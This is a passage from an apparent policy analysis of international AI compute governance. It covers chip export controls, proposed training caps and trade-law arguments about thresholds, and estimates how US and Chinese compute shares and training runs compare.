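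The MIRI draft restricts equipment because a chip factory could supply a country for many years after it left the agreement, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years. But states that already have such factories keep them, under monitoring. The complaint of denied access is strongest against this part of the draft, because the burden continues for a follower that has joined and obeyed every rule.

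### Conditional access under the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a less severe arrangement. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training and check whether states comply. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. He describes the agreement as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips. It corresponds to Article III of that treaty, which makes safeguards a condition for exports of nuclear material.

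The denial works because many steps in the advanced chip supply chain have only one to three companies, all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so only these few governments would have to cooperate. A refused state could not rely on old stock for long, since newer generations of chips would soon outperform it. Belfield would build the system in four stages: a registry of chips, a record of who is responsible for each one, security features in the hardware, and finally the refusal of chips to states outside the agency. One possible feature is a part that needs a certificate regularly renewed by another party, without which the chip slows down or stops. A follower that bought such chips would still depend on foreign permission after paying for them.

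Belfield's proposal restricts a much narrower range of goods than the MIRI draft. He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The restriction can also end, because participating states would reassess a country that came into compliance. Besides monitoring, his proposed agency would promote research, access and the sharing of benefits.

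Belfield accepts that critics may object to his plan, as they have to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for creating an "unfair divide" between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He expects that large importers without their own rules for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent limits on their purchases. His main reply is that the alternative is worse for them, because American export controls already affect the whole world market and he expects them to last. The controls he was writing about in 2024 cut China off from advanced chips completely, whereas his agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

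That reply compares the plan with existing American policy and does not show that either is fair. How much the plan helps a follower depends on the agency. If the standards are public and the same for everyone, a state that meets them is entitled to buy chips, whereas now a foreign commerce ministry decides each case. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Since every essential supplier is based in the United States or an allied country, the states judging compliance would be the same ones that now control exports.

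### The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The United States has come closest to putting such a system into practice, though without a treaty. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many advanced chips as they wished. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. All other countries were in a middle tier, each with a limit on how many it could buy.

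Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) explains that the framework required a licence to export the weights (parameters) of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. American state laws use the same threshold. In California, crossing it obliges the developer to disclose its safety practices, whereas the framework used it to restrict who outside the United States could have the model.

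The limit on chips used a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). This multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16 bits, that gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. Each country in the middle tier had a quota that CSIS converts to 49,901 H100-equivalents. In TPP, that comes to:

49,901 × 15,824 ≈ 790 million.

CSIS put the price of a full quota, which had to last through 2027, at roughly $1.25 billion. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out several ways to get more chips. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could double its quota. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years on its own account, and orders of up to about 1,700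 chips did not count toward the quota. The table converts these amounts into training time, assuming as before that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed and that the owner uses them all for one run.

| Allowance | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order exempt from the quota | 1,700 | 17 days | 4.7 years |
| Country quota | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
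| Country quota after a government agreement | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Approved company in the middle tier | 320,000 | 2 hours | 9 days |

CSIS describes the framework's stated aim as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. The quota made a training run of that size difficult for these countries but did not rule it out. A country that pooled all its chips would have crossed 10^26 FLOP in about two months. In practice, universities, hospitals, cloud providers and ministries would have shared the chips, and few countries could have stopped all other uses for that long.

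The limit would have become more restrictive over time. CSIS calculates that a quota of 50,000 H100s is equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,200 GB300s, and that by 2027 it might have covered only 6,400 of the latest chips. CSIS calls this a shrinking quota, although the total computing capacity would have stayed the same because each newer chip does more. That capacity would have fallen further behind what the United States and its favoured allies could buy.

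American officials justified the system on security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, mentions the risk from unchecked spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chips sold to a third country can also end up in China. But the White House gave another purpose too, praising one of the licensing schemes for strengthening American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home". A follower state could fairly read this as confirmation that its exclusion was intended.

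The burden was uneven within the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Switzerland, Yemen and 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that, so China would have borne part of the loss. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because they had needed a licence for every purchase and could now make small purchases without one. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, called the arrangement a "global rationing system" and warned that companies from middle-tier countries would have to race one another for the quota unless they obtained special approval.

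Companies never had to comply with most of the framework. In May 2025, shortly before the main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and that officials were not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal followed 18 months later.

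### American access controls in late 2026

The controls remained after the framework ended. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which exporters already needed a licence for advanced chips. Another American draft, which leaked and which the government withdrew before issuing, would have sorted buyers by order size. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reports that the lightest tier covered orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s (about 3,800 H100s by CSIS's conversion), and that even these small buyers could have faced strict compliance requirements.

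The United States relaxed one of its controls on chip sales to China in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications to sell certain chips there case by case, instead of presuming that they should be denied. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change applies only to exports from the United States itself, and only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which include the H100 and H200. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of the amount sold to customers for use in the United States.

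The government tightened other controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals mainly with remote access, meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American officials had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of capacity to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That is about 760 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days but would need more than ten years for one of 10^26.

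The duty applies to data centres that already have their chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner who later begins to serve such customers must obtain authorisation as well. Suppliers must also keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. A Thai or Kenyan operator with no frontier model therefore must carry out checks for the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the operator refuses to share the results, the law presumes that its supplier knows of a forbidden use.

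The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The American government justifies this by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these five countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which quotes the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. More countries may follow, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

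Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need this licence for the five countries, though they must report every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian company can. Smuggling is a concern in the region, and American officials may find American firms easier to supervise. But the exemption depends on the buyer's nationality, so even a Malaysian firm with an excellent record starts at a disadvantage. Officials may still grant licences, and it is too early to know how many applications they will refuse.

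The position in late 2026 is therefore mixed:

- **Chips:** exporters need licences for about 45 countries, and officials presume denial for some of the buyers. There is no general quota for each country.
- **Remote access:** the restrictions apply to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A Brazilian or Indian company may still rent chips abroad.
- **Model weights:** the November rule removed the licence requirement for closed models trained above 10^26 operations. Companies can still choose to keep their weights private.

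The list of restricted countries includes China and Russia, but also some of the world's weakest states, such as Afghanistan, Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic. These weak states are listed because of American arms embargoes, which have nothing to do with any plan to train large models, yet they are denied access most completely. Weaker states therefore have good grounds to complain about access, but the threshold in these controls is based on the capacity of chips. Since the United States removed its rule on model weights, none of its main export controls depends on how much compute a developer used in training. Whether a treaty on training would bring its own access controls, or could work without them, is a separate question.

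### The nuclear bargain and the suppliers

Non-nuclear states have made a similar complaint for half a century. They gave up nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of every party to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes.

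Exporting countries then began to restrict that exchange. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group decides by consensus, and each member applies its guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws. Since 1992 the guidelines have required most buyers outside the recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Since 2011 they have set stricter conditions for selling the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb.

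The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 mostly developing member countries, has objected repeatedly at the treaty's review conferences. It argues that undue restrictions on peaceful exports persist despite Article IV, and that all states should negotiate such controls together instead of leaving them to a group of suppliers. The complaint gained force in 2008, when the suppliers exempted India from their main condition at the request of the United States. India could then buy reactors and fuel while remaining outside the treaty and keeping its weapons, although other countries had given up nuclear weapons to obtain this trade.

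Suppliers reply that the right in Article IV must be exercised in conformity with the ban on acquiring weapons, and that Article III forbids exports of nuclear material without safeguards. They also argue that their guidelines help trade, because a government that trusts the buyer's safeguards is more willing to sell. In their view, a duty to facilitate exchange does not oblige any country to sell a particular item to a particular customer. The text supports their position on safeguards. It is less clear on enrichment technology, since suppliers can still refuse a state that has accepted every safeguard.

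The MIRI draft would divide trade at much the same point. Chips resemble reactor fuel, which suppliers sell fairly freely to states under inspection, and chip-making equipment resembles enrichment technology, which they guard closely. The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Scher and colleagues modelled their own preamble on it, but their wording is "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI. That is a weaker commitment than a right, and weaker than the promise in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has not settled the argument. A follower state that knew this history would have good reason to ask for more than a preamble before giving up the option of training a large model.

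## The objection that a neutral number singles out the leading states

The leading states also object that a rule naming no country can work much like one that does if most companies above its threshold come from one country. Supporters of thresholds see this concentration as a merit because the duties fall on the states best able to bear them, but an American company may see it as discrimination.

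### De facto discrimination in trade law

Trade lawyers call this de facto discrimination, meaning treatment that is equal in wording but unequal in effect. Article XVII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, expressly counts even identical treatment as less favourable if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of a country's own services or suppliers.

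In disputes over goods, WTO judges usually ask whether the foreign and domestic products compete, and then whether the rule puts the foreign products as a group at a competitive disadvantage. If it does, the government can still defend the rule by showing that it serves an accepted aim, such as protecting health, and that the difference in treatment follows from that aim.

Chile lost such a case in 1999 over a numerical threshold. Its law taxed spirits by strength, at 27% up to 35 degrees of alcohol and 47% above 39 degrees, with steep steps between. The law named no country or type of drink, but about 75% of Chilean production fell in the lowest bracket and about 95% of imports in the highest. Chile pointed out that most of the spirits sold in the highest bracket were Chilean. The judges did not think this outweighed the difference between Chilean and imported spirits, and Chile's explanations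 for the steps did not persuade them.

A 2005 case had the opposite outcome. The Dominican Republic required every cigarette importer and manufacturer to post a bond of 5 million pesos. Honduras objected that the bond cost its exporters more per cigarette, since they sold fewer. The judges rejected the claim because the difference was due to the importers' small sales rather than their nationality. Judges have since interpreted this exception narrowly.

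A compute threshold is closer to the Honduran exporters' case if American companies exceed it simply because they train the largest models, and closer to the Chilean case if the drafters chose the number to keep their own companies below it.

These rules protect foreign suppliers against laws that favour local ones, so they fit the EU's AI Act better than they fit a treaty. The United States would have to consent to a treaty cap, and the cap would bind American companies at home. But the questions the judges ask are useful for assessing both the Act and a treaty.

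### France's digital services tax

In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. It covers online marketplaces and similar services, as well as targeted advertising. A company pays only if it earns more than €750 million a year from these services worldwide and more than €25 million from them in France.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigated the tax under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the American government act against foreign practices it finds discriminatory without waiting for a WTO ruling. USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* estimated that 27 corporate groups would pay the tax, of which 17 were American and one was French. Eight of the nine groups in targeted advertising were American.

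USTR also looked at companies that escaped the tax. Carrefour, a French supermarket chain with revenue of €77.92 billion in 2018, runs online marketplaces, but they were too small to reach the threshold. Publicis, a French advertising group with revenue of €9.95 billion, sells targeted advertising, and USTR did not expect it to pay either.

Carrefour and Publicis escaped the tax because France counted only revenue from the taxed services toward the €750 million. An earlier EU proposal, on which France based its tax, used the same figure but counted a company's entire revenue. Both companies would easily have exceeded €750 million by that measure. Drafters of a compute rule make a similar choice when they decide which operations count as training.

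French politicians had also been open about their targets. Ministers spoke of the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and Finance Minister Bruno Le Maire used the label in 75 tweets before presenting the bill. Another minister said the tax "should not sanction European actors". According to the law firm White & Case, USTR formally found that the tax discriminates by intention and in operation, "including due to the selection of services covered and the revenue thresholds". USTR proposed tariffs on French goods in response and later suspended them.

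USTR was judging a complaint on behalf of its own country's industry, and no WTO panel has ruled on the tax. WTO judges look mainly at how a measure works, so they would probably give the tweets less weight. Also, ten of the 27 groups were not American. France's defence is weakest in linking the thresholds to the reasons for the tax. French officials argued that digital companies paid lower tax rates and that their users created value for them, but shoppers on Carrefour's marketplace create value for it in the same way as shoppers on Amazon's.

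### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to large online markets. The Act presumes that a company is one if it meets three tests:

- **Size:** annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion.
- **Reach:** the same service in at least three EU countries.
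- **Users:** at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and at least 10,000 active business users a year, in each of the last three years.

The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are American, and ByteDance is Chinese. Booking runs its travel site from Amsterdam, but its parent company is American, and USTR counted it as American in the French case. Five or six of the seven are therefore American, depending on how Booking is classified.

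In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, complained to the Commission that the rules appeared to target American companies. He described the fines, which can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, as a European tax on those companies. Commissioners Teresa Ribera and Henna Virkkunen replied that the Act does not target American companies and applies to any company that meets the criteria, wherever it is headquartered.

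That reply shows only that the text is neutral, which Jordan had not disputed. A better defence is that the criteria fit the problem. A company becomes a gatekeeper because many people and businesses depend on it, and the Act's thresholds measure how many do. The Commission can also correct the result when the thresholds give the wrong one. In 2024 it designated Apple's iPad operating system, although it did not meet the thresholds, and in 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace's designation because Marketplace had too few business users.

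### The EU AI Act's threshold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest version of the complaint about compute. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed 10^25 FLOP. Seven are American and one is European.

| Rule | Companies covered | American | From the EU |
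|---|---|---|---|
| French digital services tax (estimate, 2019) | 27 | 17 (63%) | 6, counting Britain |
| Digital Markets Act | 7 | 5 or 6 (71% or 86%) | 1 or 0 |
| AI Act, models above 10^25 FLOP | 12 | 7 (58%) | 1 |

The American share is thus slightly lower under the AI Act than under the tax that USTR condemned. Nagrath adds that American companies will pay most of the costs because they dominate the European market, with more than 95% of chatbot traffic against 0.03% for Chinese chatbots. Chinese companies, Nagrath argues, can then spend the difference on research and expansion elsewhere. This is a weak claim of discrimination, because the gap in costs comes from how much each side sells in Europe. A Chinese developer that offers a model above 10^25 FLOP there has the same duties as an American one.

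Nagrath's figure for the fines is also too high for general-purpose models. The maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover applies to banned practices such as social scoring. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, so 3% would be about $8.5 billion. Nagrath puts Microsoft's projected annual AI revenue at $13 billion, and only part of that comes from models. The possible fine is still large, and because it is based on total turnover, it is larger for a diversified American company than for a start-up with the same model.

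American officials have mostly attacked European regulation in general and have paid little attention to the compute threshold. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that the United States would not accept tougher foreign rules on its technology companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the US government opposes international AI rules because it thinks they hold back innovation, and that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". An official who opposes the rules for these reasons would object to a threshold regardless of which countries' companies exceeded it.

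The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among them, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These questions are not evidence of bias, because both companies had disclosed serious incidents that summer. It would be evidence of bias if the Commission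 showed a pattern of fining American companies for conduct it tolerated in others.

### What the United States would lose under a cap

A company that complies with the AI Act can keep its place in the market, but a cap on training would affect the ranking of companies and countries. The two leading states would lose different things under a cap.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Developers in both the U.S. and China have already passed its limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. But American companies have far more chips, and under a common limit they could not use the extra ones for larger training runs.

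McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think the United States would be foolish to accept this, because other countries would use the opportunity to catch up with or overtake it. They also argue that authoritarian governments would cheat, and that inspectors would need more access to models and code than anyone would grant. Better verification would address that concern, but the US lead would shrink even if every state complied.

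Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. Chinese developers learn from American models and use methods that American laboratories have already proved, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk therefore expects that limits on American compute alone would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

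A rough calculation shows how much might go. Suppose that developers quadruple their training compute each year, and that better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The effective scale of training then grows twelvefold a year. A company that gave up half its compute would fall back by

log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.28 years,

or a little over three months. Giving up nine-tenths would set it back about 11 months, more than the whole lead, unless China slowed down as well.

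### What China would lose

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual agreement.

It may seem odd that one agreement could cost the United States its lead and also hold China in second place. Which of these happens depends on the kind of limit:

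| Kind of limit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One low cap on new training, with existing models left in use | Loses the advantage of having more chips for training, but keeps the best existing models | Can train as large a model as anyone, but cannot match the models American companies already have |
| Both countries slow down in the same proportion | Keeps its lead | Stays behind |
| The United States slows down alone | Loses some of its lead | Gains ground, with fewer American advances to copy |

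Chinese suspicion centres on limits that preserve the American lead, and some American statements support that suspicion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026 but also wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

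Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, gave the Chinese reading in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, which is that a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so his comment shows which argument the authorities are willing to publish, but not what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. China's foreign ministry did dismiss the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

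The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows the risk of agreements that fix a ranking. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower figure. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later. A compute cap with one number for every state contains no such ratio, but a deal designed to preserve the American lead would have much the same effect as one.

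### How the gap affects the incentive to sign

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what signatories would want from a compute limit. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that American models are about seven months ahead, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. States would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke examines the conditions for raising the limit. An ideal condition would be accurate, meaning that states could meet it only once the danger had passed, and easy to verify. These two aims often conflict because progress in safety research is hard to measure. Finke argues that a larger gap leaves more room to favour accuracy, provided the leading state cares most about reducing risk. This implies that verification matters more when the gap is narrow.

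The same reasoning could apply to the decision to sign. If the United States led by seven months, it could lose that lead to a secret Chinese project that inspectors took half a year to find. A three-year lead would leave more time to detect cheating, but the United States would give up more by accepting a cap. China has more to gain from a halt if it is far behind and needs time, but may prefer to keep going and try to overtake if it is close behind. Finke only outlines such incentives and does not model them, so this remains conjecture.

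The effect on the leading states also depends on the terms of exit. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If the limit lapsed after five years, American companies could use their larger stock of chips again, so the United States would lose its lead only temporarily, though China could use those years to improve its chip industry. The agreement in the MIRI draft might last for decades and would require a departing state to give up its large clusters, so neither country could expect to return to its old position.

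### When an unequal effect is justified

A supporter of thresholds can reply that any rule against a dangerous activity most burdens whoever does the most of it. A ban on discharging oil at sea burdens a country with many tankers more than a landlocked one, and few people would call that discrimination. On this view, the number of American companies above the threshold is not by itself evidence of discrimination.

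Trade law accepts this defence only when the rule's distinctions match the harm. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes because they attracted young smokers, but it exempted menthol. Almost all the clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. Indonesia challenged the ban at the WTO and won in 2012. The judges accepted that protecting young people was a legitimate aim, but menthol attracts them in the same way as the banned flavours, by masking the harshness of tobacco.

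A supporter of a compute threshold would therefore have to show that danger rises with training compute around the chosen number, which is disputed. The training runs the rule doesn't cover would also have to be less dangerous than those it does. An exemption for military training would fail this test, as the exemption for menthol cigarettes did.

A compute threshold would also be easier to defend if no other rule could be shown to do the same job with a less one-sided effect. Finke mentions limits based on what a system can do, such as copying itself or carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Such limits would follow the harm more directly, but nobody has yet defined the capabilities precisely enough to stop developers from gaming the tests. The AI Act combines the two approaches. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission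 can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

The drafters' reasons for choosing a number are also evidence of whether it was meant to single anyone out. French ministers had named the companies they wanted to tax. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, give the reason that nobody knows when training becomes dangerous, which applies equally to a laboratory in California and one in Hangzhou.

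Even if a supporter could show all this, it would answer the American complaint better than the Chinese one. The danger of large training runs is a reason for both countries to stop them, but it does not justify letting American companies keep the best models and most of the chips in the meantime. China could accept the whole argument about danger and still refuse to sign on those terms.

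## Which states each threshold catches today

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds mostly agree that the United States and China carry out nearly all of the largest training runs, and public data support this for the highest thresholds. But a treaty that set its threshold a hundred times lower, or counted chips instead of training runs, would impose duties on many more states. Which states a threshold catches also depends on whether the treaty assigns a training run to the state that hosts the chips, the home state of the company that owns them, or the home state of the company that uses them.

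### National shares of compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at 5%.

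An older count gave China a larger share. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, recorded more than 500 large clusters of chips. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15%. The list covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so a few missing sites could change a country's share. It also rounds the figures for Chinese clusters and omits their names to protect sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese cluster data as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

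China's share of AI compute is smallest when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, with Google alone owning about a quarter of the world total. The full American share is higher because the 71% excludes companies such as CoreWeave and xAI.

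The 5% for China omits smuggled chips, the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers, and any computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds all three and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

- 0.46 million from legal purchases of foreign chips
- 0.45 million from smuggling
- 0.90 million from Chinese chipmakers, about three-quarters of it from Huawei
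- 1.03 million that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries

The world total is about 20 million, so China would have access to about 14%. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and everyday use, is nearly the same. But the first estimate has a wide 90% range, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mainly because outsiders know little about smuggling and remote use.

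| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent abroad | Early 2026 | No estimate | About 14% (range 9–24%) |

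On every measure the United States has several times as much compute as China, and China has more than any other single country. The H100-equivalent may understate what China can do, since it counts only arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power and a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may run finished models for users better than an H100. But arithmetic is the right measure for a training threshold, because the threshold is a number of operations.

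### What smuggling adds

Traders have smuggled advanced chips into China through other countries, in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, although the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by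 the amount each probably sells. The median estimate was 530,000 by the first method and 700,000 by the second. The two estimates are not fully independent, since some of the same cases appear in both.

The median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's AI compute. Including it would raise the share that Chinese companies own from just over 5% to a little over 8%. The low end of the range would put their share at about 6.5% and the high end at about 12.5%. At the high end, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's compute. Counting the smaller Chinese chipmakers as well adds about another percentage point, which brings the ownership figure close to Epoch AI's location-based estimate of 10%. Epoch AI used a different method, so the match may be partly luck.

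Smuggling therefore does not change the ranking of the two countries, but it could matter a great deal for a treaty with a low threshold. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A single order of 300 H100s would be enough to exceed the MIRI draft's cap within about 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a hundred such orders in the same time.

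### Models above 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also be above 10^26, but the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. All three models come from American companies.

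A threshold of 10^26 FLOP in effect binds only one state, judging by the models that outsiders have been able to measure. The largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, GLM-4-Plus from the Beijing company Zhipu, is listed at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have needed almost three times as much compute to reach the threshold.

The list ends in mid-2025, however, and many developers do not reveal how they train their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models or how long they trained them. It concludes that nobody can fully substantiate the comparison between American and Chinese training compute in recent years. Most of the missing figures are for American models, and filling those in would lengthen the American list without adding a state. A Chinese training run above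 10^26 FLOP would add China, and the public data do not rule out that one has already taken place.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. Its chart includes only models with a numerical estimate, so it has the same gap.

### Models above 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP

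The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP reaches more countries. Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably crossed it by mid-2025:

| Home state of developer | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia |
| China | 4 | Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei |
| France | 2 | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco |

Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but the table lists it as American because its parent company is American. If DeepMind's six models counted as British, the United States would have 20 models and Britain would become the fifth state on the list.

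Eight of the 33 models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate of training compute. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and the computing power available to their developers. It believes another 22 models are below the threshold but could not rule them out. For many closed language models, it had to estimate training compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

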